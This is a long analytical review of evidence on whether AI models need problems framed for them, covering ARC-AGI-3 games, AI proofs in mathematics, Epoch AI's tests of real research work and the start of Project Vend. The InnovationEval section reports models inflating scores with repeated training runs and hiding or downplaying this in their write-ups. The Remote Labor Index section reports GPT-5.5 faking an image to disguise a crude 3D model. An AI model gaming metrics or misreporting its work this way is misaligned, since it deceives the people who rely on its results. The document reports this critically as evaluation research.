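| Relevant facts | A closed world, visible on one grid | Which shapes and properties matter |
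| Actions | A list of at most seven | What each one does |
| Test of success | The game applies it and announces the next level | What it checks |

The closed world is perhaps what helps the player most. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and no randomness. If a key turns the container once, it will turn it again in the same situation, so one experiment can settle a question. The player also never has to wonder whether something outside the grid is responsible, as the bakery manager did before she found out about the bus stop.

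The player chooses from a short list of actions and doesn't have to invent any. Selecting a cell offers up to 4,096 choices, but all of them are visible. None of the games requires the player to come up with anything like the manager's idea of a stall.

A player gets feedback after every move and can easily recover from mistakes by restarting the level or, in some games, undoing a move. Finishing a level shows at once that the player's theory was good enough, though it may not show why, as with Opus in ka59. The manager would need weeks of trading to learn whether the stall was a good idea, and by then the weather or a competitor might have changed the result.

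*ARC-AGI-3* describes "goal-setting" as choosing what to aim for from the agent's "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the environment. But the prompt tells the model to win, and the designers have already decided what counts as winning, so the model has to discover a goal rather than choose between several reasonable ones. It can also rely on the goal being reachable, so it never has to recognise an impossible task, which o1-preview failed to do when it wrote plans for block puzzles that had no solution. Models that run a shop for months have neither the guarantee of a reachable goal nor the quick feedback that the games give.

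### Which claims lose ground

The spring results supported the supplied-frame claim. The models had ample opportunity to experiment, but they mistook new games for old ones and kept to theories that the evidence had refuted. By September, the claim was false of the best model for two parts of the frame, at least in worlds of this kind. Astra worked out the goal and which facts mattered in hidden games without a hint, usually in fewer moves than a person. Fable 5.2's score with the standard harness makes it hard to credit memory aids. The claim could still hold for the parts of the frame that the games supply, because these results don't test whether a model can think of an action that nobody has listed or decide what should count as success.

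Marcus holds roughly this view. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers can be checked. ARC Prize is cautious for similar reasons. It calls Astra a step change but doesn't regard it as artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

The results also count against the interpolation claim, because the designers made the games by hand, kept the test games hidden and avoided resemblance to known games. The main doubt is whether the models had trained on similar material. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that companies had trained models on huge numbers of generated puzzles resembling those in its two predecessors, which used still pictures. When Gemini 3 worked on one of those earlier tests, its reasoning trace used the benchmark's own code for colours, such as 3 for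 green, although the prompt never mentioned it. A company could also generate thousands of practice games, and the hidden games would then be more like a model's training than they appear. The scores can't rule this out. Such practice might teach a model to look for a target picture, but it would still have to find out in each new game whether there was one and what the keys did.

Whether the in-principle claim holds up depends on how it is stated. The version that rests on an endless regress of rules is very hard to defend, because Astra found the hub in s5i5 without being given a rule for finding it. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that their argument concerns large worlds, and that a game on a grid is a small world in Savage's sense, however little the player knows about it at first. That is a fair description of ARC-AGI-3, and it means that their claim now needs a test outside a game.

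## Open problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems have no known answers, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose designers knew how to win them. Open problems are therefore a better test of whether models only interpolate from their training data, but they leave largely untested whether models can work without a problem already formulated for them.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. The exact maximum is too hard to find for large *n*, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows with *n*.

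A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs that are one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbours one unit away and each pair contains two points. A finer grid can give more pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, moving three steps right and four steps up covers a distance of √(3² + 4²)/5 = 1. Each point then has 12 neighbours one unit away, so there are about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 neighbours and about 8*n* pairs, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

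Erdős proved that a well-chosen grid gives at least *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. This exponent falls very slowly towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and offered $300 and later $500 for a proof or disproof. There was good reason to believe him, since nobody had improved on the grid in almost 80 years, and in 2023 three mathematicians proved the conjecture for almost every other way of defining distance on a plane.

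In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. For infinitely many *n*, the proof constructs an arrangement with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The new arrangements beat the grid only with an enormous number of points. If *C* were 1, Erdős's exponent would not fall below 1.014 until *n* had more than 10^30 digits. A small example in Understanding AI has 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. Nobody could have found the counterexample by drawing points or running a computer search on a few thousand of them.

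### How the counterexample works

The points of Erdős's grid can be written as *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers, the Gaussian integers, belong to one of infinitely many number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain how the model used more complicated ones. In such a system, each number corresponds to a point with *f* coordinates, where every coordinate is itself a position on a plane. The numbers therefore form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The construction then has three steps:

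1. Take all the grid points within a bounded region of this space.
2. Find many steps from one grid point to another that move every coordinate by exactly one unit. The step of three right and four up does this in Erdős's grid, where there is only one coordinate.
3. Keep one coordinate of each point and discard the rest. The points now lie on an ordinary plane, and each of those steps joins two points that are one unit apart.

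Suppose this produces at most *b*^*f* points and at least *a*^*f* pairs, with *a* larger than *b*. Then

log(pairs) / log(points) ≥ (*f* log *a*) / (*f* log *b*) = log *a* / log *b*

The right-hand side is above 1 and doesn't depend on *f*. So the number of points can grow without limit while the exponent stays above a fixed value, which Erdős thought was impossible.

The hard part is keeping *a* larger than *b* as the number systems become more complicated. Number theorists already knew how to build an infinite sequence of systems, called a class field tower, whose grids do not become too sparse. The model combined this sequence with a known way of producing many suitable steps from a fixed set of prime numbers. Erdős had instead used more and more primes in a single number system.

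Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who contributed to the paper by Alon and colleagues, explains why experts could easily miss this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another number system, keep it fixed and take more points. That gives the same bound whichever system one chooses, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity. He thought of letting the complexity increase but found the idea "very scary", because such calculations take a long time and often fail.

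### Dead ends and changes of direction

OpenAI's model produced the proof in one run, and people then used Codex, another OpenAI model, to improve the exposition. The first model's reasoning trace is public only as a rewritten summary, which two experts produced with Codex, according to Quanta Magazine. The summary may leave out dead ends or make them look tidier than they were.

Arul Shankar, another contributor to the paper by Alon and colleagues, writes that most of the trace was about constructing a counterexample rather than proving the conjecture. The model moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics until a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", after which it worked out the proof methodically. In another passage, it considered that the best arrangements might need numbers of enormous degree, a measure of how complicated their number system is, and suggested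 that this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples."

The model's approach could have been simpler in two ways. It avoided one type of class field tower because of possible "nuisances", but the mathematicians found that type slightly easier to work with. It also used many primes, and Sawin later saw that one was enough.

In OpenAI's later tests, the model disproved the conjecture only about half the time, even with the largest token budget, according to Understanding AI. The publicly available GPT-5.5 also disproved it when a mathematician gave it a small hint.

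*New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (2026) gives a fuller record of failed attempts, drawn from a conversation with a language model about a different open problem. The problem is to find the largest network in which each node has a limited number of links and can reach every other node within a limited number of steps. Many of the searches failed. Sometimes the model repaired a few faults in a candidate network. When small repairs could not work, it asked instead how a short route could carry enough information to distinguish every destination. None of the failed constructions appears directly in the final one, and the paper doesn't claim that they led to it. The conversation does show the model changing how it represented the problem, as well as trying more answers.

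### The cycle double cover conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

The cycle double cover conjecture states that every finite graph without a bridge has a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice. A graph is a collection of points joined by lines called edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two, and no loop can pass through one. The corners and edges of a cube, for example, form a graph, and the outlines of its six faces are such a collection of loops, since each edge borders two faces. Face outlines also provide the loops for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on a flat page without crossings, so the difficulty lay in the graphs that can't be drawn this way.

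OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in just under an hour with 64 subagents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Several mathematicians had posed the conjecture independently about 50 years earlier. Carmesin confirms in *The cycle double cover theorem* that the proof is correct.

OpenAI's published instructions to the model, *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, define a graph, a bridge, a cycle and a double cover, then tell the model to resolve the conjecture completely. Few problems are formulated more completely. The prompt also tells the model not to give up, which Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* presents as the key to its success. That instruction may have kept the model working, but it gave no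 mathematical help.

The Riemann hypothesis is far more famous. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

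Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files passed, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the proof also passed a second, independently written checker. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

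A person did much more of the mathematical work here than in OpenAI's two proofs. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he had Claude work with him on combining ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided them both to the right setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. At one point the argument needed a long chain of repeated constructions for a sum over numbers up to *X*, and Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

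| Problem | Who chose it | Who chose the approach | What else people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI, from a collection of Erdős's problems | The model | Checking, a simpler proof and a value for δ |
| Cycle double cover | OpenAI | The model | A prompt with exact definitions, and checking |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Checking, and a shorter proof written with Claude |

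### What "close to the training data" could mean

These proofs refute the interpolation claim if it means that models can only reproduce solutions they have read, because no solutions existed. On the unit distance problem, the training data would also have favored the wrong answer, since most experts who wrote about the conjecture believed it.

A defender can say instead that the training data contained all the ideas the model needed. This is largely true of the unit distance proof. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier work in number theory, and note that other mathematicians had used class field towers to build codes and pack spheres. Understanding AI concludes that the model cleverly combined existing ideas without introducing a new technique.

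Mathematicians also recombine known techniques. The people who brought class field towers into coding theory had not invented them, and we still regard their results as new. If this counts as interpolation, so do most published proofs, and interpolation is not a weakness particular to models. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" has the same difficulty. A model may have retrieved each ingredient, but it also had to find that they could be used together in a problem about points on a plane.

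Melanie Matchett Wood makes the best case that the proof was within easy reach. She believes number theorists with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they later spent studying the model's proof. But she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. This suggests that the model's main advantages were that it had broad knowledge and searched where experts saw little hope of success.

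After OpenAI announced its result, the researchers behind *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the same problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that was already in use before the announcement. They ran it in a harness that used many agents and kept a record of partial results and failed attempts. The paper reports that the system had no internet access and arrived at the same central approach over 15 rounds of exploration. That a second model reached the same idea makes it less likely that the first was merely lucky. It also suggests that the idea was not very far from what such models had already learned.

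The mathematician Timothy Gowers offers a way to make "far" more precise. In his contribution to Alon and colleagues, he proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints can be coded in *k* binary digits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

The first term is included because an expert without hints could try all 2^*k* possible sequences. Ten binary digits allow 1,024 sequences, which a patient searcher might work through, but 40 allow about a trillion. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length alone would warrant.

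For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This hint takes a single digit, but Gowers had thought about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, is to use a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers says he is "speculating wildly", but he guesses that the whole sequence of hints would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a longer one, because it used several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

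This makes the interpolation claim testable, as the claim that models find only proofs that an expert could reconstruct from a few hints. In May, Gowers bet that this limit would not last, and expected AI solutions that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Riemann proof is a strong candidate for such a solution, because experts with access to the same literature had failed to find a proof for more than a century and a half. Its length alone doesn't show that it exceeds the limit, since a long proof may follow from a short hint, and Alpöge supplied some of the hints himself. But Claude had to find a great deal after his guidance ended, and it is hard to believe that a few generic suggestions would have led another expert through the rest.

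### Selected successes

Companies can choose which successes to announce. Daniel Litt observes in Alon and colleagues that the best autonomous results so far have come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some. Wood warns that one success doesn't show how often models have claimed false proofs. A critic could reasonably suspect that the solved problems happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about advanced AI, argues in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that the Riemann hypothesis is less open to this suspicion, because people had named it for decades as the problem whose solution by AI would be a warning sign.

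*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids selection bias in another way, by drawing conjectures at random. It measures how often models refute a conjecture with an "off-the-shelf" counterexample, one that any specialist would think of trying. Some refutations were even simpler. A model answered a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element. It answered another conjecture with a graph with a single point, which it labelled a "literal counterexample".

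The models often seemed to distinguish the conjecture as worded, which they had answered, from the question the mathematician had in mind. Some responses included a paragraph headed "Scope", which said that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and listed changes that would rule it out. This is better than how reasoning models handled missing premises, where they often identified the gap and guessed anyway. A good collaborator would go on to try to settle the revised conjecture, but saying how a statement should change is a start on reformulating the problem, even if the original statement supplied most of the formulation.

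### Finding the relevant facts and choosing the question

The unit distance proof weakens, in one respect, the claim that models need a problem framed for them, because it required the kind of restructuring that Simon associated with hard theorems. Erdős's question is about points and distances, but the answer came from number theory, and nobody told the model that number systems of increasing degree were relevant. The model also had to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and it mostly pursued the option that experts considered unlikely.

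Earlier systems relied more on people to frame the problems. In late 2025, four mathematicians published a study that tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve computer programs, on 67 mathematical problems. According to Understanding AI, people had to turn each problem into an optimisation problem and then turn the output into usable mathematics. With the unit distance problem, the model went directly from the question to a proof.

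Yet people chose the question in every one of these cases. They also chose the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge disproved in July 2026 with Claude Fable. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting the problem. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It says that if such a rule passes a standard test based on its derivatives, another rule of the same kind can undo it. Alpöge's counterexample turns both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) into (0, 2, 0), so no rule can undo it. Anyone can check that in a few minutes.

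Choosing what to prove also matters within a single project. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) calls this a research capability of its own. When an agent can't prove a step, it can propose a further claim to get past it, then another to support that one. It may prove something correct in every round and get no closer to solving the original problem. The paper's remedy is a harness with two extra roles, one that looks for counterexamples to proposed inferences and one that works backwards from the original question. In one problem, a counterexample showed which requirement to drop. The models could evidently adjust an intermediate goal, but the harness was what made them return to the main one.

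There is much less evidence that models can pose a fruitful question, make an important conjecture or introduce a useful definition without a problem to start from. Litt contrasts models, which work through lists of problems, with mathematicians, who follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Many people in his field work on long research programmes, where AI had made little difference by May. OpenAI made the same distinction when it announced the unit distance result, saying that "People choose the problems that matter". Gowers, however, guesses in the paper by Alon and colleagues that AI will soon be very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

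Evidence on whether models can pose good questions is missing partly because of how companies test them. Proving a famous conjecture is a convincing demonstration because mathematicians already agree that the conjecture matters and can check whether the proof is correct. There is no comparable test for a new question. Thomas Bloom judges a result by whether it has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, which takes expert judgement and sometimes years. To test question-posing, researchers could give a model a group of recent papers, mix its proposed questions with some from mathematicians, and ask specialists to rank them without knowing who wrote which. They would then have to wait to see which questions led to new mathematics. Erdős's question was almost 80 years old before anyone learned that its answer involved class field towers.

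## Research work at Epoch AI judged by the standard for employees

In mathematics, someone else had chosen the question and experts agreed on what counted as an answer. In an ordinary research job, a manager asks for "a short article on these results", and the employee has to work out much of what the manager wants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models can do this by giving them its own work and grading them as it would grade its staff.

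### Tasks from Epoch's own work

Epoch AI's first, small test was *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), in which senior researcher Anson Ho gave models three of his own tasks. He argued that most benchmarks contain only "clean", close-ended tasks because researchers want to grade them automatically. His example was OpenAI's GDPval, a costly set of realistic tasks from many professions. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, yet AI still had little visible effect on the economy.

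The models failed all three of Ho's tasks. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with over forty parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a forecasting survey but left out some of the survey's questions. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some faults but introduced new ones, and he decided he would rather start again. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, copied an article to another website but made up the footnotes.

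Copying footnotes is a fully formulated task, so not every failure here was a failure to formulate the problem. But Ho expected the article to take models longest, although he found it much easier than the web page himself. He gave them an even chance of managing the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028.

By October, Epoch had a larger test. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the work by hand against a rubric of what an employee's work has to get right.

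A request like this gives a broad goal and some of the relevant facts. The model has to find the rest, choose among the many things one can do with a computer, and judge when the work is good enough to hand in. Unlike the bakery manager, who asked the owner, the model can't ask what the request meant, so in that respect the test is harder than a real first week at work.

### Why 65% is a failed task

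Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric. Epoch would need 100% to hand a task over. At 65%, an employee still has to check every item, because nobody knows in advance which third is wrong, and then fix the faults. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. They add that 65% of the rubric may be much less than 65% of the way to automation, because models may be meeting the easier items.

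Failures on single items compound, as errors on single moves did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a rubric has 20 independent items and a model meets each 65% of the time, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82%, it meets them all about once in 53 attempts, and at 97%, more than half the time. Real rubric items are not independent, but a model's average score can probably still rise a long way before it passes a single task, and then it may pass many in quick succession.

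The standard is also strict because Epoch compared a model's only submission with what it expects of finished work, while researchers routinely revise their drafts after comments. Ho's forty comments did not make Opus 4.5's article good enough in February, but Opus 4.5 was a much weaker writer and analyst than the October models, which might benefit more from revision.

The leading models did best on coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. In one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to infer Epoch's standard from them. It still produced a chart so crowded that it communicated little, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one. Models had become very good at inferring what a small picture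 in the corner of the ARC-AGI-3 games was for, but those games moved to the next level when a guess was correct, whereas Fable 5.1 got no feedback that its chart was too crowded.

Hong and colleagues also report that they dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Leaving out a task that a model can do lowers its average score and partly explains why models failed every task in the test. However, somebody has probably already decided what a basic chart should show, and Fable 5.1 failed when it had to make that decision itself.

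### A faulty setting reported as a finding

The most instructive failure in the October test came from a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other language models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

If a model runs out of budget while still writing its trace, there is no answer to grade. The missing answers are also unlikely to be a random sample, since harder questions tend to need longer traces. Suppose two models would each get 80 of 100 questions right if they could finish. The first writes short traces and always finishes, but the second writes long ones and runs out of tokens on 22 questions, ten of which it would have got right. The scores are then 80 and 70, and a reader concludes that the second model is less capable, although a larger budget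 would remove the difference.

Astra had the facts it needed, because it had chosen the budget and could see the empty answers. It also had a goal, to find out how capable the models were. But its test of success lacked a rule for deciding which runs count as measurements. A run that stops before the model can answer measures the budget instead of the model. Without that rule, Astra had no reason to connect the empty answers with the budget it had set, so it treated them as a result when they should have made it start over.

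More than a fifth of the runs had returned nothing, and finding such faults is the main reason for doing a pilot. But Astra explained the evidence within the experiment it had already designed, like the manager who keeps adjusting the price of the rolls. This is what one would expect of a solver that keeps its first framing of a problem despite evidence against it.

People make Astra's mistake too. Apple's researchers gave models zero for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, and so recorded an error in the test as a limit of the models. We also can't tell from a single case how often the mistake happens.

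A follow-up could test whether Astra was unable to notice the problem or only needed a reminder to look for it. Researchers could add one sentence to the request, such as "Check that every run had room to finish." If Astra then raised the budget and ran the pilot again, the supplied-frame claim would describe the failure well. They would also need a matching case in which the budget is ample and the models return nothing for some other reason, to detect a model that attributes every empty result to the budget.

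### Results in November

Epoch tested newer models a few weeks later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models met Epoch's lower standard for contractors when analysing a data centre.

In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That may explain why they relied on first attempts, since a model that rates its draft as the best available has no reason to write another. More time or a larger budget would not help much if the model can't tell which version is better.

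The two leading models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so the 17-point gap must come from something those benchmarks measure poorly. The gap may also depend on the kind of work Epoch does. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but reports that it is bad at software engineering. Epoch's tasks are few and come from a single organisation, so they are better evidence that leading models fall short of a demanding standard than of how those models rank.

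Fable's rise from 65% to 82% from one version to the next is large, even though neither version met the employee standard on any task. In the 20-item example, the same rise makes getting all 20 items right about a hundred times as likely.

### Whether a fixed objective makes the difference

Models do much better on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, so it would need about 43 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert would in 100.

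That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it grows about tenfold in ten months, so the best model last December would have been less than a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

*TasteVal* and Astra's pilot both involve choosing and interpreting experiments, but *TasteVal* fixes the objective, so the model can tell whether an experiment has brought it closer. At Epoch, the model also had to decide what a good experiment would be. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Perhaps models choose actions very well once somebody has settled the goal and the test of success, but poorly otherwise, as the supplied-frame claim predicts.

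However, the models also did badly on another Epoch test that had a fixed objective. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which a model has to invent a training technique that beats a strong existing method on specified measures. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

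Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's seems to be copied from earlier methods and, on a generous reading, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high, so a useless method can look like progress. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention them at all. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores.

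So a fixed objective is not enough. Owen and Bye wanted a better technique, and the measures were only a way to recognise one. The two models understood the difference but optimised for the measures anyway, much as some models noticed that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking. Astra's failure in the pilot was different, since nothing suggests it had noticed the flaw. A better task description might have helped Astra, but it would hardly help a model that already knows what a fair comparison requires.

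The division of labour may explain the difference between the two tests' results better than the objective does. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in a separate experiment Fable 5 received its full text. They did not need to come up with the idea themselves, yet none matched the original result. Carrying out the idea was evidently difficult, and in *TasteVal* the coding agent did that work. The two tests also used different models, and inventing a technique as good as a published one may be harder than choosing informative experiments.

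The fixed objective is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence does not separate its effect from other possible causes. Epoch could test this by running its research-design tasks in two versions, one as they stand and one with a stated objective, with the same coding agent carrying out the experiments in both. A large improvement in the second version would show that the missing objective was the problem.

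### Freelance projects and messy tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests models on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, there are 240 projects, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Three people judge by majority vote whether a client would accept the model's work in place of the professional's, and Scale Labs gives their rate of agreement as 94.4%. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's work was judged acceptable on 2.5% of the projects. In the latest results, from July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The failures are poor evidence that models can't frame a problem, because much of the framing is already done in the briefs. In one, the client wants a copy of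 an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colours of gold. Fable 5 correctly identified what to make, but its ring was not up to professional quality. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe such tasks as well-defined and fairly self-contained.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates AI models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. It reports much lower performance on "messier" tasks. METR scored messiness by counting how many of 16 factors each task had, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to the analysis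 as quoted in *the length of horizons*. With each extra factor, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But success rates rose over time at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks.

That finding covers models up to early 2025 and tasks much tidier than Epoch's, so it can't establish that progress on real research work keeps pace today. Several of the factors also have little to do with framing. A task can be messy because it has to be finished in real time, even if its goal and rules are clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

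### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do.

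One good reason to expect such a gap is that a reliable reward is harder to build for writing than for code. Epoch AI's Anson Ho made this argument in February about his own writing, and added that coding is the more lucrative market.

The Remote Labor Index shows why using a model as the judge may not solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of earlier models. It was far too generous with newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. If developers trained a model on the approval of a judge that didn't open the file,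 they would reward the model for this kind of fakery.

Human judges are better but disagree with each other. For a test called TASTE, which is unrelated to *TasteVal*, Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test could miss a modest improvement.

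Kapoor and his co-authors' view is weakest in its claim that the gap is "growing". The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months, although part of this came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work. Fable gained 17 points on Epoch's tasks between two versions. METR looked for a widening gap on messy tasks and found none.

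Whether a gap is growing can also depend on how one measures it. Suppose models go from 90% to 99% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 40% on open-ended ones. The gap shrinks from 70 to 59 percentage points. But the odds of success rise elevenfold on verifiable tasks, from 9:1 to 99:1, and less than threefold on open-ended ones, so the gap in odds widens. Both descriptions are correct, but neither is enough to forecast when models will be able to do a particular job.

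The contrast also combines whether a task has an easy, reliable check with whether it is well-structured, and a task can have one property without the other. The advertisement in one freelance project was well-structured, since it came with a voiceover, a style, a length and a purpose, but no program can reliably measure its quality. Astra's pilot had an easy check, since a one-line program could have counted the empty answers and compared them with the token budget, but nobody had told Astra to check. Better automatic judges might help with the advertisement, but in the pilot the model would have to think of the check itself.

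Kapoor and his co-authors have better support for what they say about organisations. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, but even Epoch, an organisation that studies AI, has so far only partly automated making them.

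## Running a shop for months

Each of Epoch's tasks ended with a single piece of work, but running a shop is ongoing. Stock runs out, customers make unexpected requests, and a bad decision can cost money for weeks. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with real stock, money and customers. The experiment, Project Vend, was still running in mid-2026.

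### The first shop

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports on the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The report doesn't mention whether extended thinking was on.

Claudius was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was also told that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee. Claudius could search the web, send emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

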